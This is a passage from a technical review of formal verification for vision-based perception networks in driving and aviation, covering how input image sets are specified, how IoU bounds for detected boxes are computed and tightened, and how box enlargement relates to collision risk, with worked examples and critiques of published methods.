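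Even a simple set of images, such as the blends on the line between two pictures, can depart far from the intended scene. Blending a picture of the pedestrian at 30 m with one at 29 m produces two faint, overlapping pedestrians, with feet 50 and 52 pixels below the horizon, instead of one pedestrian at 29.5 m, so there is no single true box. Blends make more sense when the object of interest stays still, as in Luo and Liu's aircraft images, where only the pasted people and vehicles fade in.

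Fewer dimensions make the set easier to split. Cutting two dimensions into 20 parts each gives 400 cells, whereas halving every dimension of a 52-by-52-pixel colour image once gives $2^{8112}$ cells. For brightness and contrast, the verifier can work directly with the two dimensions. Each disturbed pixel is $a x_i + b$, where $x_i$ is the fixed original value, so the disturbance becomes an extra first layer with inputs $a$ and $b$. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes an existing tool, Semantify-NN, that also adds such parameters for rotation and translation.

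A small, realistic set of images can still be hard to verify. Durand and colleagues vary the position or angle of the camera. For each pixel of the new view, they compute where its content lay in the original photograph, interpolate between the neighbouring pixels and enclose the result between straight line segments. A yaw of up to 5 degrees varies a single parameter, yet they verified only 25% of handwritten digits, 7% of small object photographs and no traffic signs. For a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, they verified 1% of images under 1-degree rotations and 16% under 10 cm translations. The traffic-sign result may reflect weak networks, since these did badly even against pixel noise, and many of the runs timed out.

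Their geometry is exact for a rotating camera in any scene, except at the edges of the image, where new content comes into view. For a moving camera, it assumes a flat scene in which no object blocks another. This assumption suits a road marking or a sign, but not a pedestrian in front of parked cars.

### Including the simulator in the proof

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, proposed a way to avoid describing images at all. A simulator makes its images from parameters that already include the pedestrian's position. If $s$ is a list of scene parameters, $g$ the simulator and $p$ the perception network, the property is

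$$\forall s \in S:\quad \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \epsilon.$$

The simulator's parameters determine both the set of input images and the reference answer, and the simulator becomes part of the program to verify. In practice, the network needs to recover only the parameters that matter, such as where the pedestrians are.

In their tiny demonstration, the simulator is a script that draws one-pixel obstacles on a black image of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels. The network must output a change of direction if any obstacle lies in the lower half. Their tool translates the trained network into a logical formula, and general-purpose solvers then search for a missed obstacle. One solver, z3, reported that none exists, after 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds for the three sizes. The other three solvers all reached the one-hour time limit on the largest size. They count only 19,650 possible images at that size, so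 trying them all would have been quicker.

The printed excerpt of the solver file also looks wrong. The file should assert the violation, that an obstacle is present and the network misses it, but the last line appears to assert that the network detects it. Unless the outputs are numbered the other way round, a result of "no solution" would mean that the network never detects an obstacle.

In this toy world, an obstacle is a white pixel by definition. A realistic simulator's rendering code would have to become part of the formula, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that to future work.

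In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) did much of that work for two kinds of scene reconstructed from images. One is a Gaussian splat, a cloud of up to a million coloured, partly transparent blobs. The other is a neural radiance field, which uses networks to give the colour and opacity at each point in space. Their program applies bound propagation to the rendering steps to find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of camera positions. An ordinary verifier then takes these bounds as its input. Sorting the blobs by distance would make the bounds very loose, so the program compares the blobs in pairs to determine which can hide which.

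Using a detector based on YOLO2, they moved the camera along a line near a truck and required at least one box to stay above a confidence threshold. In the Gaussian splat, they verified 42% of the intervals along the line, while 47% passed a test on sampled images. In the radiance field, they verified 71%, and 100% passed the sampled test. The threshold in the radiance field was 0.12, which is low for a safety requirement. The condition, as they describe it, also doesn't specify where the box must be.

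Accuracy takes a lot of computing time. One experiment with a classifier viewing a car from 8 m away split a full circle of camera positions into 62,832 intervals, each less than a millimetre long, and verified 77% of them in about 15 hours. At that spacing, the approach from 30 m to 23 m in the example scene would take nearly 9,000 intervals. One reason for the long computing time is that the program bounds each pixel independently. Although the camera positions vary along only one dimension, the detector again receives a range for every pixel, and these ranges include combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

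Such a proof also assumes that the reconstructed scene matches the real one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of these neural scene models an open question. Its method checks statistically whether the model used in the proof still fits each new environment.

### Learning the step from scene to image

Instead of translating a simulator, engineers can train a small network to imitate one. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did this for a network that estimates the distance to a lane line:

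1. They recorded 10,000 views of a lane line in the driving simulator AirSim and reduced each to 16 by 16 pixels. The simulator supplied the distance $d$ to the line and the car's yaw angle $\theta$.
2. They trained a decoder $G$ that turns $d$ and $\theta$ into an image.
3. On the same images, they separately trained the network under test, $P$, which estimates $d$.
4. They joined the two and divided the ranges of $d$ and $\theta$ into 400 cells. For each cell, they used a solver to check whether $|P(G(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25$ m throughout.

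The solver proved 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided, in about 208 hours. Each cell spans roughly 13 cm and half a degree. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, which is more useful for repairing the network than a pattern of noise. In a second experiment, the decoder also had a learned input for the width of a gap in the line. With a looser tolerance of 0.5 m and only a small part of the range covered, the solver proved 37% of cells.

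Serrano and colleagues state that correctness holds only "modulo" the decoder. This matters because errors in the decoder and the estimator can cancel. If the decoder draws the line 0.2 m too close and the estimator adds 0.4 m, the joined network is off by 0.2 m and passes, although the estimator is off by 0.4 m on a real image. Training both networks on the same data could make errors that cancel more likely.

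Pixel noise could help close this gap. If every camera image $x$ taken at $(d, \theta)$ lay within some radius of the generated image, a proof covering that radius around each generated image would also cover the camera images. But the radius would have to be large, because where the decoder misplaces the edge of a black-and-white line by one pixel, the error at that pixel is the full range from black to white.

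Later work made the generators more realistic and the proofs more complete. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies an emergency braking system that must stop the car before it hits a stationary obstacle. Its generator takes the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, that change the scene's appearance but not its geometry. An earlier generator for the same task, a generative adversarial network (GAN), varied its images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a range of those numbers did not correspond to any range of conditions.

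They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With the earlier grayscale GAN, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 and finding failures in the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 3,868 unsettled. However, the GAN's images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 to held-out simulator frames, where 1 means identical. Their own colour generator reaches 0.823, but with it they have settled only part of the set so far, over 80% of the cells.

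The choice of perception network involves a similar trade-off. A convolutional network, which verification tools handle well, had an average distance error of 0.38 m and yielded 120 proved cells in about ten hours of GPU time. The larger attention-based network from the original benchmark had an error of 0.17 m but yielded only 10 proved cells.

Researchers disagree about how much variation a generator should have. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) objects that generators with random inputs produce images a real camera would not, and uses one image per state instead. Akinwande and colleagues reply that this leaves out the changes in light and weather that make the problem hard. Their own set of images is too broad, because the lighting can change at every step, so it includes scenes that flicker 20 times a second. They also train and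 test on frames from a simulator, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

### Selecting images by a learned condition

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation directly from a camera image. It aims to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". The output condition is easy to specify because linear inequalities on the waypoint can define "far to the left". For the input condition, letting every pixel take any value produced counterexamples without any texture, which experts rejected.

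They described the bend with a second network instead. People mark which training images show a road bending right, and a small classifier $h$, the characterizer, learns to recognise them from the values of neurons near the output of the Audi network. The verifier then ignores the image and all the earlier layers. It searches for neuron values $n$ in a permitted set $\tilde{S}$ such that

$$h(n) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \psi(r(n)) \text{ holds},$$

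where $r$ stands for the remaining layers and $\psi$ is the dangerous output. If no such $n$ exists, the property holds for every image that the characterizer recognises and whose neuron values lie in $\tilde{S}$.

They built $\tilde{S}$ from training images of a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on those images, the proof covers only that range. These ranges alone were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. In the car, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves the permitted set, because the proof no longer applies.

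Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left on a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which is the more plausible way to leave the road. They suspected that a limitation of the network itself prevented the second proof.

Characterizers for other conditions failed. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded the information. If so, the waypoint barely depends on the neighbouring cars. That would be an important finding about the network, but it also means that this method cannot specify how the network should react to those cars.

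The proof assumes that the characterizer is right about every image, including those outside its training data. Cheng and colleagues also give a statistical version. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it, the claim holds with probability $1 - \gamma$. For the same miss rate, this probability is higher when the condition is rarer. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a fifth of them, $\gamma$ is only 1%, but the proof doesn't cover that fifth of the bend images.

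In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) removed the need to train a characterizer for each condition. They map a vision network's internal values to those of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, so that engineers can write conditions using named concepts. They demonstrated the method on a classifier of everyday objects. A driving specification written this way would depend on whether CLIP's representation of a bend matches the road engineer's definition, and on whether the map between the two networks preserves that representation.

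## Bounding the overlap of predicted and true boxes

Once the images and the reference answer are settled, the engineer has to choose a condition on the output. For detectors, the most common choice is a minimum IoU with the true box, as in the runway property of Cohen and colleagues. With $X$ as the input set, $b(x)$ as the highest-scoring box in image $x$ and $g$ as the fixed true box, the property is

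$$\forall x \in X:\quad \mathrm{IoU}(b(x), g) \ge t.$$

The threshold $t$ is usually 0.5, which is a convention in object detection and says nothing by itself about safety.

To see why this is awkward to check, let the predicted box have left and right edges $l$ and $r$ and lower and upper edges $d$ and $u$, and mark the edges of the true box with a star. The overlap $I$ and the union $U$ are

$$I = \max(0,\, \min(r, r^*) - \max(l, l^*)) \times \max(0,\, \min(u, u^*) - \max(d, d^*)),$$

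$$U = (r-l)(u-d) + (r^*-l^*)(u^*-d^*) - I.$$

Bound propagation handles sums and multiplication by constants well. It can also handle the minima and maxima, because they are piecewise linear, like ReLU, the common network step that replaces negative values with zero. The products and the final division in the IoU are harder because both operands are uncertain. Two published methods get around this difficulty.

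### Appending the condition to the network

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, get rid of the division. The union is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the condition:

$$\frac{I}{U} > t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I - t\,U > 0.$$

Layers added to the end of the trained network compute $I$, then $U$, then $I - tU$. The specification only has to require that this last output is positive, a form that ordinary verifiers already accept. ReLUs can compute the maxima, since $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$.

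Elboher and colleagues call the new condition linear and say that it needs only subtraction and multiplication by a known number, which is true only of the last step. $I$ and the area of the predicted box are each an uncertain width times an uncertain height, so their verifier, α,β-CROWN, still has to bound products of two network outputs.

This route lets the verifier carry its linear formulas from the pixels to $I - tU$, so it can track edges that move together. Suppose that noise can shift a 100-by-100 box by up to 10 pixels in each direction without changing its size. The worst overlap is then 90 by 90 pixels, and the IoU is $8{,}100/11{,}900 \approx 0.68$. A method that bounds each edge's movement separately has to allow for a box that shrinks to 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64. For a threshold of $t = 0.65$, only a method that tracks the edges together can prove that the overlap is large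 enough.

### Bounding the edges first

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, do not modify the network. An existing verifier computes a range for each of the predicted box's four edges. A separate program then computes the lowest IoU possible within those ranges. If the result is at least $t$, the property holds.

The naive version of the second step applies interval arithmetic to each part of the formula. Take a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box whose edges are centred on the true ones but uncertain by 10 pixels each. The overlap is at least 80 by 80, or 6,400 square pixels. The predicted area is at most 120 by 120, or 14,400. The union is therefore at most $10{,}000 + 14{,}400 - 6{,}400 = 18{,}000$, and the bound is

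$$\frac{6{,}400}{18{,}000} \approx 0.36.$$

This fails $t = 0.5$, but the calculation combines the overlap of an 80-by-80 box with the area of a 120-by-120 box, and no single box has both. The first route would be loose for the same reason if the verifier used plain intervals, which would give a lower bound on $I - 0.5U$ of $6{,}400 - 9{,}000 = -2{,}600$.

The exact minimum turns out to be easy to find. Hold three edges still and move the left edge $l$ to the right:

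- While $l$ is outside the true box, the move trims off area that the true box does not cover. The overlap stays the same, the union shrinks and the IoU rises.
- Once $l$ is inside the true box, the move also cuts into the overlap. If the predicted box has height $h$ and the overlap has width $w_I$ and height $h_I$, each pixel of movement takes $h_I$ from the overlap and $h - h_I$ from the union. The IoU then changes at the rate

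$$\frac{-h_I\,U + I\,(h-h_I)}{U^2} \;=\; -\,\frac{h_I\,\big[\,U - w_I(h-h_I)\,\big]}{U^2}.$$

The term $w_I(h-h_I)$ is the area of the part of the predicted box directly above and below the overlap. This part belongs to the union but lies outside the true box, so the expression in square brackets is at least the area of the true box. The rate is therefore negative, and the IoU falls until no overlap is left, after which it stays at 0.

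So the IoU rises until the edge reaches its true position and never rises after that, wherever the other three edges are. On any interval, such a function is lowest at one of the two ends. By symmetry, the same is true of the other edges. Starting from any box in the ranges, we can move $l$ to one end of its range without raising the IoU, then do the same with $r$, $d$ and $u$, which puts the box at a corner of the ranges, with every edge at one of its limits. Four edges with two limits each give sixteen corners, and the smallest IoU among them is the exact minimum over the ranges.

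For the 100-by-100 example, the sixteen corners fall into six groups:

| Predicted box | Corners | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80, inside the true box | 1 | 0.640 |
| 80 in one direction; 100 in the other, shifted by 10 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 100 × 100, shifted by 10 in both directions | 4 | 0.681 |
| 80 in one direction, 120 in the other | 2 | 0.690 |
| 120 in one direction; 100 in the other, shifted by 10 | 4 | 0.692 |
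| 120 × 120, around the true box | 1 | 0.694 |

The worst case is 0.64, which passes $t = 0.5$ comfortably.

The worse end of an edge's range can depend on the other edges, so choosing it for each edge separately isn't safe. For example, the left edge of a 100-pixel-wide box might be predicted anywhere from 12 pixels outside its true position to 10 pixels inside it. If the other three edges are correct, the outer position gives the lower intersection over union (0.893 against 0.900). If the predicted box is only half as tall as the true box, the inner position gives the lower value (0.450 against 0.472). When an edge's whole range lies on one side of its true position, the far end is always worse.

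The formulas printed by Cohen and colleagues do not quite match their explanation. Their text places the minimum at a vertex of the ranges, but the formula appears to include only two boxes, one with all four edges at their lower limits and the other with all four at their upper limits. In the example, both are shifted 100-by-100 boxes, each with an IoU of 0.681, so a program written from the formula would wrongly approve $t = 0.65$. The printed naive formula also adds the overlap in the denominator instead of subtracting it, which gives an upper limit of 0.44 for a set that contains the perfect box. Anyone reimplementing the method should derive the formulas again.

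The same uncertainty in pixels lowers the bound much more for small boxes. The pedestrian's box in the example scene is 17 by 57 pixels. An uncertainty of 3 pixels on each edge gives a worst-case IoU of 0.58, and 4 pixels gives 0.46. At 9 pixels the ranges of the left and right edges meet, so the box could have no width and the bound drops to 0.

### The runway and digit experiments

Cohen and colleagues tested both versions on two small networks, using 40 images for each. Each network outputs only the four coordinates of one box. The first finds a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, placed at random on a black background of 90 by 90 pixels. The second, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, finds a runway in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The runway images are synthetic views of the domestic airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, from 0.6 to 2 km away. The runways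 measure 70 to 706 pixels, presumably in area, since the images are only 256 pixels wide. A square with an area of 70 pixels fails $t = 0.5$ once each edge is uncertain by about 1.2 pixels.

The table gives the share of runway images verified at $t = 0.5$. The edge ranges come from CROWN, which bounds the network with linear formulas. The grey levels are calculated on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such networks. If the values run from 0 to 255, the disturbances are 255 times smaller.

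| Disturbance | Size | Grey levels out of 255 | Naive bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on each pixel | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise on each pixel | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise on each pixel | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact bound is clearly worth computing, as it takes almost no time compared with the network. But the noise is so small that, even at the largest size in the table, no pixel changes by a whole grey level. The original is therefore the only image in the input set that can be stored in whole grey levels, and these proofs cover rounding errors better than camera noise. The brightness results cover changes about ten times as large because a single number controls the whole disturbance.

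The way the verifier bounds the network matters at least as much as the way it bounds the IoU. With CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation but gives looser bounds, the exact IoU bound verifies 8.3% of the runway images at the smallest noise instead of 97.2%, and with plain intervals it verifies nothing. For the digits at a noise of 0.0004, the exact bound verifies 35.9% with CROWN-IBP and 66.6% with CROWN, while the naive bound verifies none.

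The samples are small, and their size is not entirely clear. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that 36 of the 40 runway images were counted. The jump from 25.0% to 97.2% would then be from 9 images to 35. But for a contrast change of 0.03, the percentages are 13.4% and 38.1%, and no whole number of images out of 40 or fewer gives 13.4%.

In images from one approach to a runway, the lower bound on the IoU was weakest when the runway was far away. With a brightness change of 0.002, it fell to 0.34 in one distant image. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability of the network, although a low bound doesn't prove that any image in that brightness range has an IoU that low. A distant runway also appears smaller, so the same looseness in the bounds on the predicted box lowers the IoU bound more. A distant pedestrian would raise the same difficulty.

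They also considered a landing system in which a second network receives the part of the image around the box and locates the runway's corners. Earlier work had verified such a network for noise of only 0.00000001, compared with 0.0002 for the detector, and they take the smaller number as the limit for the whole system. They call this combination naive, and neither proof covers the case where noise moves the box and so changes the crop that the second network receives.

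### Comparing the two routes

Elboher and colleagues ran both methods on networks built to the Airbus design. On 680 questions about digits, their appended layers produced 183 proofs and 240 counterexamples, while the separate exact IoU bound, with CROWN-IBP, produced 240 proofs and no counterexamples. On the runways, the appended layers produced 135 proofs and 259 counterexamples, while the IoU bound produced 263 proofs. They conclude that their method settles about 70% more questions.

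I would be wrong to read that as a win for the layers themselves.

The extra answers are all counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN's built-in search, which could also run alongside the edge method. The comparison also leaves out the strongest Airbus variant, which uses full CROWN bounds, because that variant did not support the noise sizes in the test. The runway network has a mean IoU of only 0.52 on clean images, so some of the counterexamples at $t = 0.5$ are probably images that it gets wrong even without noise. The text reports 434 settled runway questions, but the proofs and counterexamples in the table add up to 394.

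In the same paper, the result depends strongly on $t$. For a traffic-sign detector with noise of 0.0001, all 100 images were verified at $t = 0.5$, 84 at $t = 0.6$ and 55 at $t = 0.7$. The detector's mean IoU on clean images is 0.73, so at $t = 0.7$ many images have an IoU barely above the threshold, or not above it at all, even without noise.

### Detectors that output a centre and a size

Widely used detectors such as SSD and YOLO output corrections to preset anchor boxes rather than edges, and a formula turns these corrections into a centre, a width and a height. Converting these into separate edge ranges loses information about how the edges move together. Suppose that the centre of the 100-by-100 box is uncertain by 5 pixels in each direction, and its width and height by 10 pixels. Each edge can then move by 10 pixels, and the sixteen-corner check again gives an IoU of 0.64. But the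 left edge can only be 10 pixels too far right if the box is both narrow and shifted to the right, and in that case the right edge is in the correct place. The actual worst case is a 90-by-90 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.81.

Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, compute this tighter value. They keep the edges as the unknowns but constrain them in pairs:

$$2c_{\min} \le l + r \le 2c_{\max}, \qquad w_{\min} \le r - l \le w_{\max},$$

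where $c$ is the horizontal position of the centre and $w$ the width, with a matching pair for the vertical direction. The formulas that turn corrections into centres and sizes only ever increase, so a range of corrections gives an exact range of centres and widths. The corners of the new region are no longer enough to find both the smallest and the largest IoU, because an edge can pass its true position partway along a boundary. The program therefore checks 13 candidate points in each direction, or 169 combinations, and discards those outside the region.

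Noise can also change which candidate box scores highest. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the higher score. The program computes the IoU bound for every box that could score highest and reports success only if all of them pass.

Brückner and colleagues tested an SSD with 11 million parameters, a reduced YOLOv2 and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million parameters each. These networks are far closer to real detectors than the Airbus ones. They tested each model on 50 images that it got right. For the SSD, they verified 45 images at a brightness change of 0.05 and 40 at 0.1, and found counterexamples for all the others. For the YOLOv3-tiny version with the larger input, 128 by 128 pixels, they verified all 50 at 0.1 and 42 at 0.3.

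They reached these sizes partly by limiting the disturbances to brightness, contrast and motion blur, each controlled by very few numbers. They give no results for independent noise on every pixel. They also changed the networks, retraining YOLOv3 to shrink its images by taking the average of each small block, which is linear, instead of the largest value. Its accuracy hardly changed (a mean average precision of 86.6% instead of 86.9% for the smaller model), but at a brightness change of 0.3 they verified all 50 images, compared with 15 for the original design. A carmaker could make the same change, though the proof would then apply only to the modified network.

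Results for the largest disturbances need careful interpretation. The smaller YOLOv3 model passed on 28 of 50 images at a brightness change of 1.0. If 1.0 spans the full range from black to white, a real camera would record a blank image at that change. Adding a constant to every pixel without capping the values at white keeps all the detail that an overexposed photograph loses.

On the SSD, their IoU ranges were more than 50% narrower than those from the edge method, but the total running time was about the same. At a brightness change of 0.05, the verifier processed 1,192 subproblems in 405 seconds with the tighter bound and 1,236 in 390 seconds with the looser one. When a verifier can split the input set, a loose IoU bound means it needs a few more splits. For the Airbus result, Cohen and colleagues bounded each network once without splitting, so loose bounds left images unproved.

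### Rotated boxes

Many driving systems detect objects in three dimensions, with boxes that can rotate to match a car's heading. *COMMIT* (2024), a method for systems that combine several sensors, describes each box by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for rotation. It runs the detector on many randomly disturbed inputs to get a range for each number, then uses these to derive ranges for the corner positions and a lower bound on the IoU. It splits the disturbance range into small intervals, divides the permitted error probability among them and reports the lowest IoU bound it finds. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, so it is weaker than the proofs above.

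Rotation is a problem for flat boxes too. If the camera rolls by 5 degrees, the pedestrian's 17-by-57 rectangle leans, and the smallest upright box around it grows to about 22 by 58 pixels. A detector that outputs exactly this box has an IoU of only 0.76 with the original, even if the centre has not moved. *VerifIoU* (Rossetti, 2026) proposes replacing the true box with a polygon of, say, 256 corners that turns with the image, and bounding the predicted box's overlap with that polygon, but does not implement this.

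### Overlap lost on the target hardware

A verifier usually checks the trained network, but the vehicle may run a converted copy whose outputs differ slightly because it uses less precise numbers or a different order of operations. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, calculate how much this difference can reduce IoU, so that engineers can set aside a margin for it.

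They place the origin inside the overlap and look at one corner of the boxes at a time. Let the true corner be at $(p^*, q^*)$ and the trained network's corner at $(p, q)$, closer to the origin in both directions. If the converted network can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, the worst case moves the corner further in:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\min} = \frac{(p-\varepsilon)(q-\varepsilon)}{p^*\,q^*}.$$

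Similar formulas cover a corner that lies too far out in one or both directions. For a 90-by-90 prediction centred in a 100-by-100 true box, the distances from the centre to the sides are 45 and 50 pixels, and the IoU is 0.81. A conversion error of 1 pixel lowers the IoU to $44^2/50^2 \approx 0.77$, so the trained network needs an IoU about 0.04 above the threshold.

The formulas assume that the conversion error is smaller than the network's error in each coordinate. Otherwise an edge could cross to the other side of its true position, as it would for a perfect prediction. The formulas also assume symmetrical errors, since one corner gives the IoU of the whole box only in that case. The sixteen-corner check needs neither assumption. An engineer can widen each edge range by $\varepsilon$ before running it, so that one proof covers both noise and conversion error. In the earlier example, 10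 pixels of uncertainty from noise and 1 from conversion give a worst IoU of $78^2/100^2 \approx 0.61$.

That proof depends on a value of $\varepsilon$ that holds for every image in the set. Valot and colleagues measure the difference on test samples and leave a sound proof of the limit to future research. Their experiments use two helicopter models rather than a detector. One model estimates the aircraft's weight and can tolerate a difference of 0.008. A 32-bit version on an embedded processor differed by at most 0.0000007, while a version with 12-bit integers differed by 0.02 and failed. For detectors, they propose recalculating the average precision with the worst-case IoU for several values of $\varepsilon$ and choosing the largest value that still meets the requirement. This protects an average over the test set, whereas the widened edge ranges protect each verified image.

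## Box properties tied to collision risk

In the example scene, a detector can keep its IoU at 0.5 and still cause a collision. If the predicted box has the correct sides and top but covers only the upper half of the pedestrian, its IoU is exactly 0.5. Its lower edge is about 22 pixels below the horizon instead of 50, so the planner estimates the pedestrian's distance as 69 m instead of 30 m. If the detector keeps missing the lower half as the car approaches, the estimate falls to 30 m only when the true distance is 13 m. If the car then brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, it still hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

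A higher threshold would prevent this. If the lower edge is $e$ pixels too high and the true box is $h$ pixels tall, the overlap is at most a fraction $1 - e/h$ of the true box. The union is at least the whole true box, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le 1 - \frac{e}{h}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{IoU} \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; e \le (1-t)\,h.$$

The hazard analysis allowed an error of about 7 pixels on a pedestrian 57 pixels tall, which requires $t \approx 0.87$. For the same 5 m margin, the threshold also rises with distance, from 0.82 for a pedestrian at 20 m to 0.92 at 50 m.

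These thresholds constrain the other edges more tightly than necessary. At $t = 0.87$, a box fails if its left edge alone is 2.5 pixels too far in, which is 7.5 cm at 30 m. An uncertainty of one pixel on each edge lowers the worst-case IoU to 0.85, so a verifier would have to bound the error on all four edges to less than one pixel to prove a requirement that concerns only one of them.

An IoU threshold of 0.5 also rejects harmless boxes. A box twice as wide as the pedestrian, with the correct top and a lower edge 10 pixels too low, has an IoU of 0.425. With this box, the planner puts the pedestrian at 25 m and brakes earlier than necessary. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show a similar pair of boxes, an unsafe one with an IoU above 0.5 and a safe one with an IoU below 0.5. They propose calling a detection safe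 if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box.

IoU shows the same weakness on recorded traffic. In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) checked whether each object overlapped an enlarged outline of the car, once using the box from a lidar (laser-scan) detector and once using the object's measured shape. The mean IoU was 0.903 when both checks reported a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU could not distinguish correct collision warnings from wrong ones in this test.

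### Enlarging the box until it covers the object

An engineer who has only an IoU guarantee can still get full coverage by enlarging every predicted box. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove how much enlargement is enough. Let $P$ be the predicted box and $G$ the true box, both upright, with an IoU of at least $\alpha$. Multiplying the width and height of $P$ by

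$$k = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

while keeping its centre fixed always makes it cover $G$. The proof works through the overlap $I$ of the two boxes:

1. The union is at least as large as $G$, so $I$ covers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $G$. If $G$ is $r_x$ times as wide as $I$ and $r_y$ times as tall, then $r_x r_y \le 1/\alpha$. Neither ratio is below 1, so neither can exceed $1/\alpha$.
2. Let $w$ be the width of $I$. $G$ is at most $w/\alpha$ wide and contains $I$, so it extends past either side of $I$ by at most $w(1/\alpha - 1)$. Enlarging $I$ by $k$ moves each side outwards by $(k-1)w/2$, which equals that distance when $k = 2/\alpha - 1 = (2-\alpha)/\alpha$. The same argument applies to the height, so the enlarged $I$ covers $G$.
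3. $P$ contains $I$, and this remains true when both grow by the same factor about their own centres. In each direction, containment means that the distance between the centres is at most the difference between the half-widths. Enlargement leaves the centres where they are and multiplies that difference by $k$, which is at least 1. The enlarged $P$ therefore covers the enlarged $I$, and with it $G$.

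No smaller factor works in every case. If $P$ has the full height of $G$ but covers a fraction $\alpha$ of its width, starting from one side, it must be scaled by exactly this factor to reach the other side. The half-height box in the example scene is the vertical version of this case. For an IoU of 0.5 the factor is 3, and tripling the box moves its lower edge down 28 pixels, exactly to the pedestrian's feet.

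Tripling the box has a serious drawback when the detector was already right. A perfect box around the pedestrian at 30 m grows to 50 by 170 pixels, and its lower edge drops to 107 pixels below the horizon, from which the planner computes a distance of 14 m. On an ordinary approach, the car would start braking 64 m from the pedestrian. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* gives a formula for the required deceleration, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If the pedestrian steps out at 30 m, the formula gives 3.7 m/s² for the true distance and 9.7 m/s² for the distance computed from the enlarged box. The car would brake as hard as it could when gentle braking would have been enough, and a driver close behind might not react in time.

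Enlarging a box sideways also creates phantom obstacles. If another sensor supplies the distance, a car 1.8 m wide appears to be 5.4 m wide. With lanes 3.5 m wide, the enlarged box of a car in the middle of the next lane reaches almost a metre into the automated car's lane.

Planners usually keep some distance from every box anyway, and this buffer can replace part of the enlargement. If the planner adds $X$ metres on each side and no object of the class appears wider than $W$ metres, Schuster and colleagues show that a factor of

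$$k' = \max\!\left(k - \frac{2X}{W},\; 1\right)$$

is enough for the width. Their example is a car under German traffic law, at most 2.5 m wide and 7 m long. Seen diagonally, it can appear 7.43 m wide, so a buffer of 0.5 m only reduces the factor from 3 to 2.87. The same buffer removes the need for sideways enlargement altogether for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide, but a pedestrian with a pram who appears 1 m wide still needs a factor of 2. The engineer has to use the widest case, because the buffer is a fixed length while the possible error grows with the object.

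The 5 m stopping margin in the example scene acts as a vertical buffer. With 7 pixels of error allowed at the lower edge, the height needs a factor of about 2.5 instead of 3. A perfect box would still put the pedestrian at only 16 m.

Real boxes rarely need the full factor. Schuster and colleagues measured how much a YOLOv5 detector's boxes had to grow in width to cover the cars in 738 simulated training images:

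| Minimum IoU | Factor from the theorem | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Setting the factor to the average plus a wide statistical margin is risky, because rare errors can be large enough to exceed it. For an IoU of at least 0.5, the average plus six standard deviations is 1.78, but one car needed a factor of 2.26.

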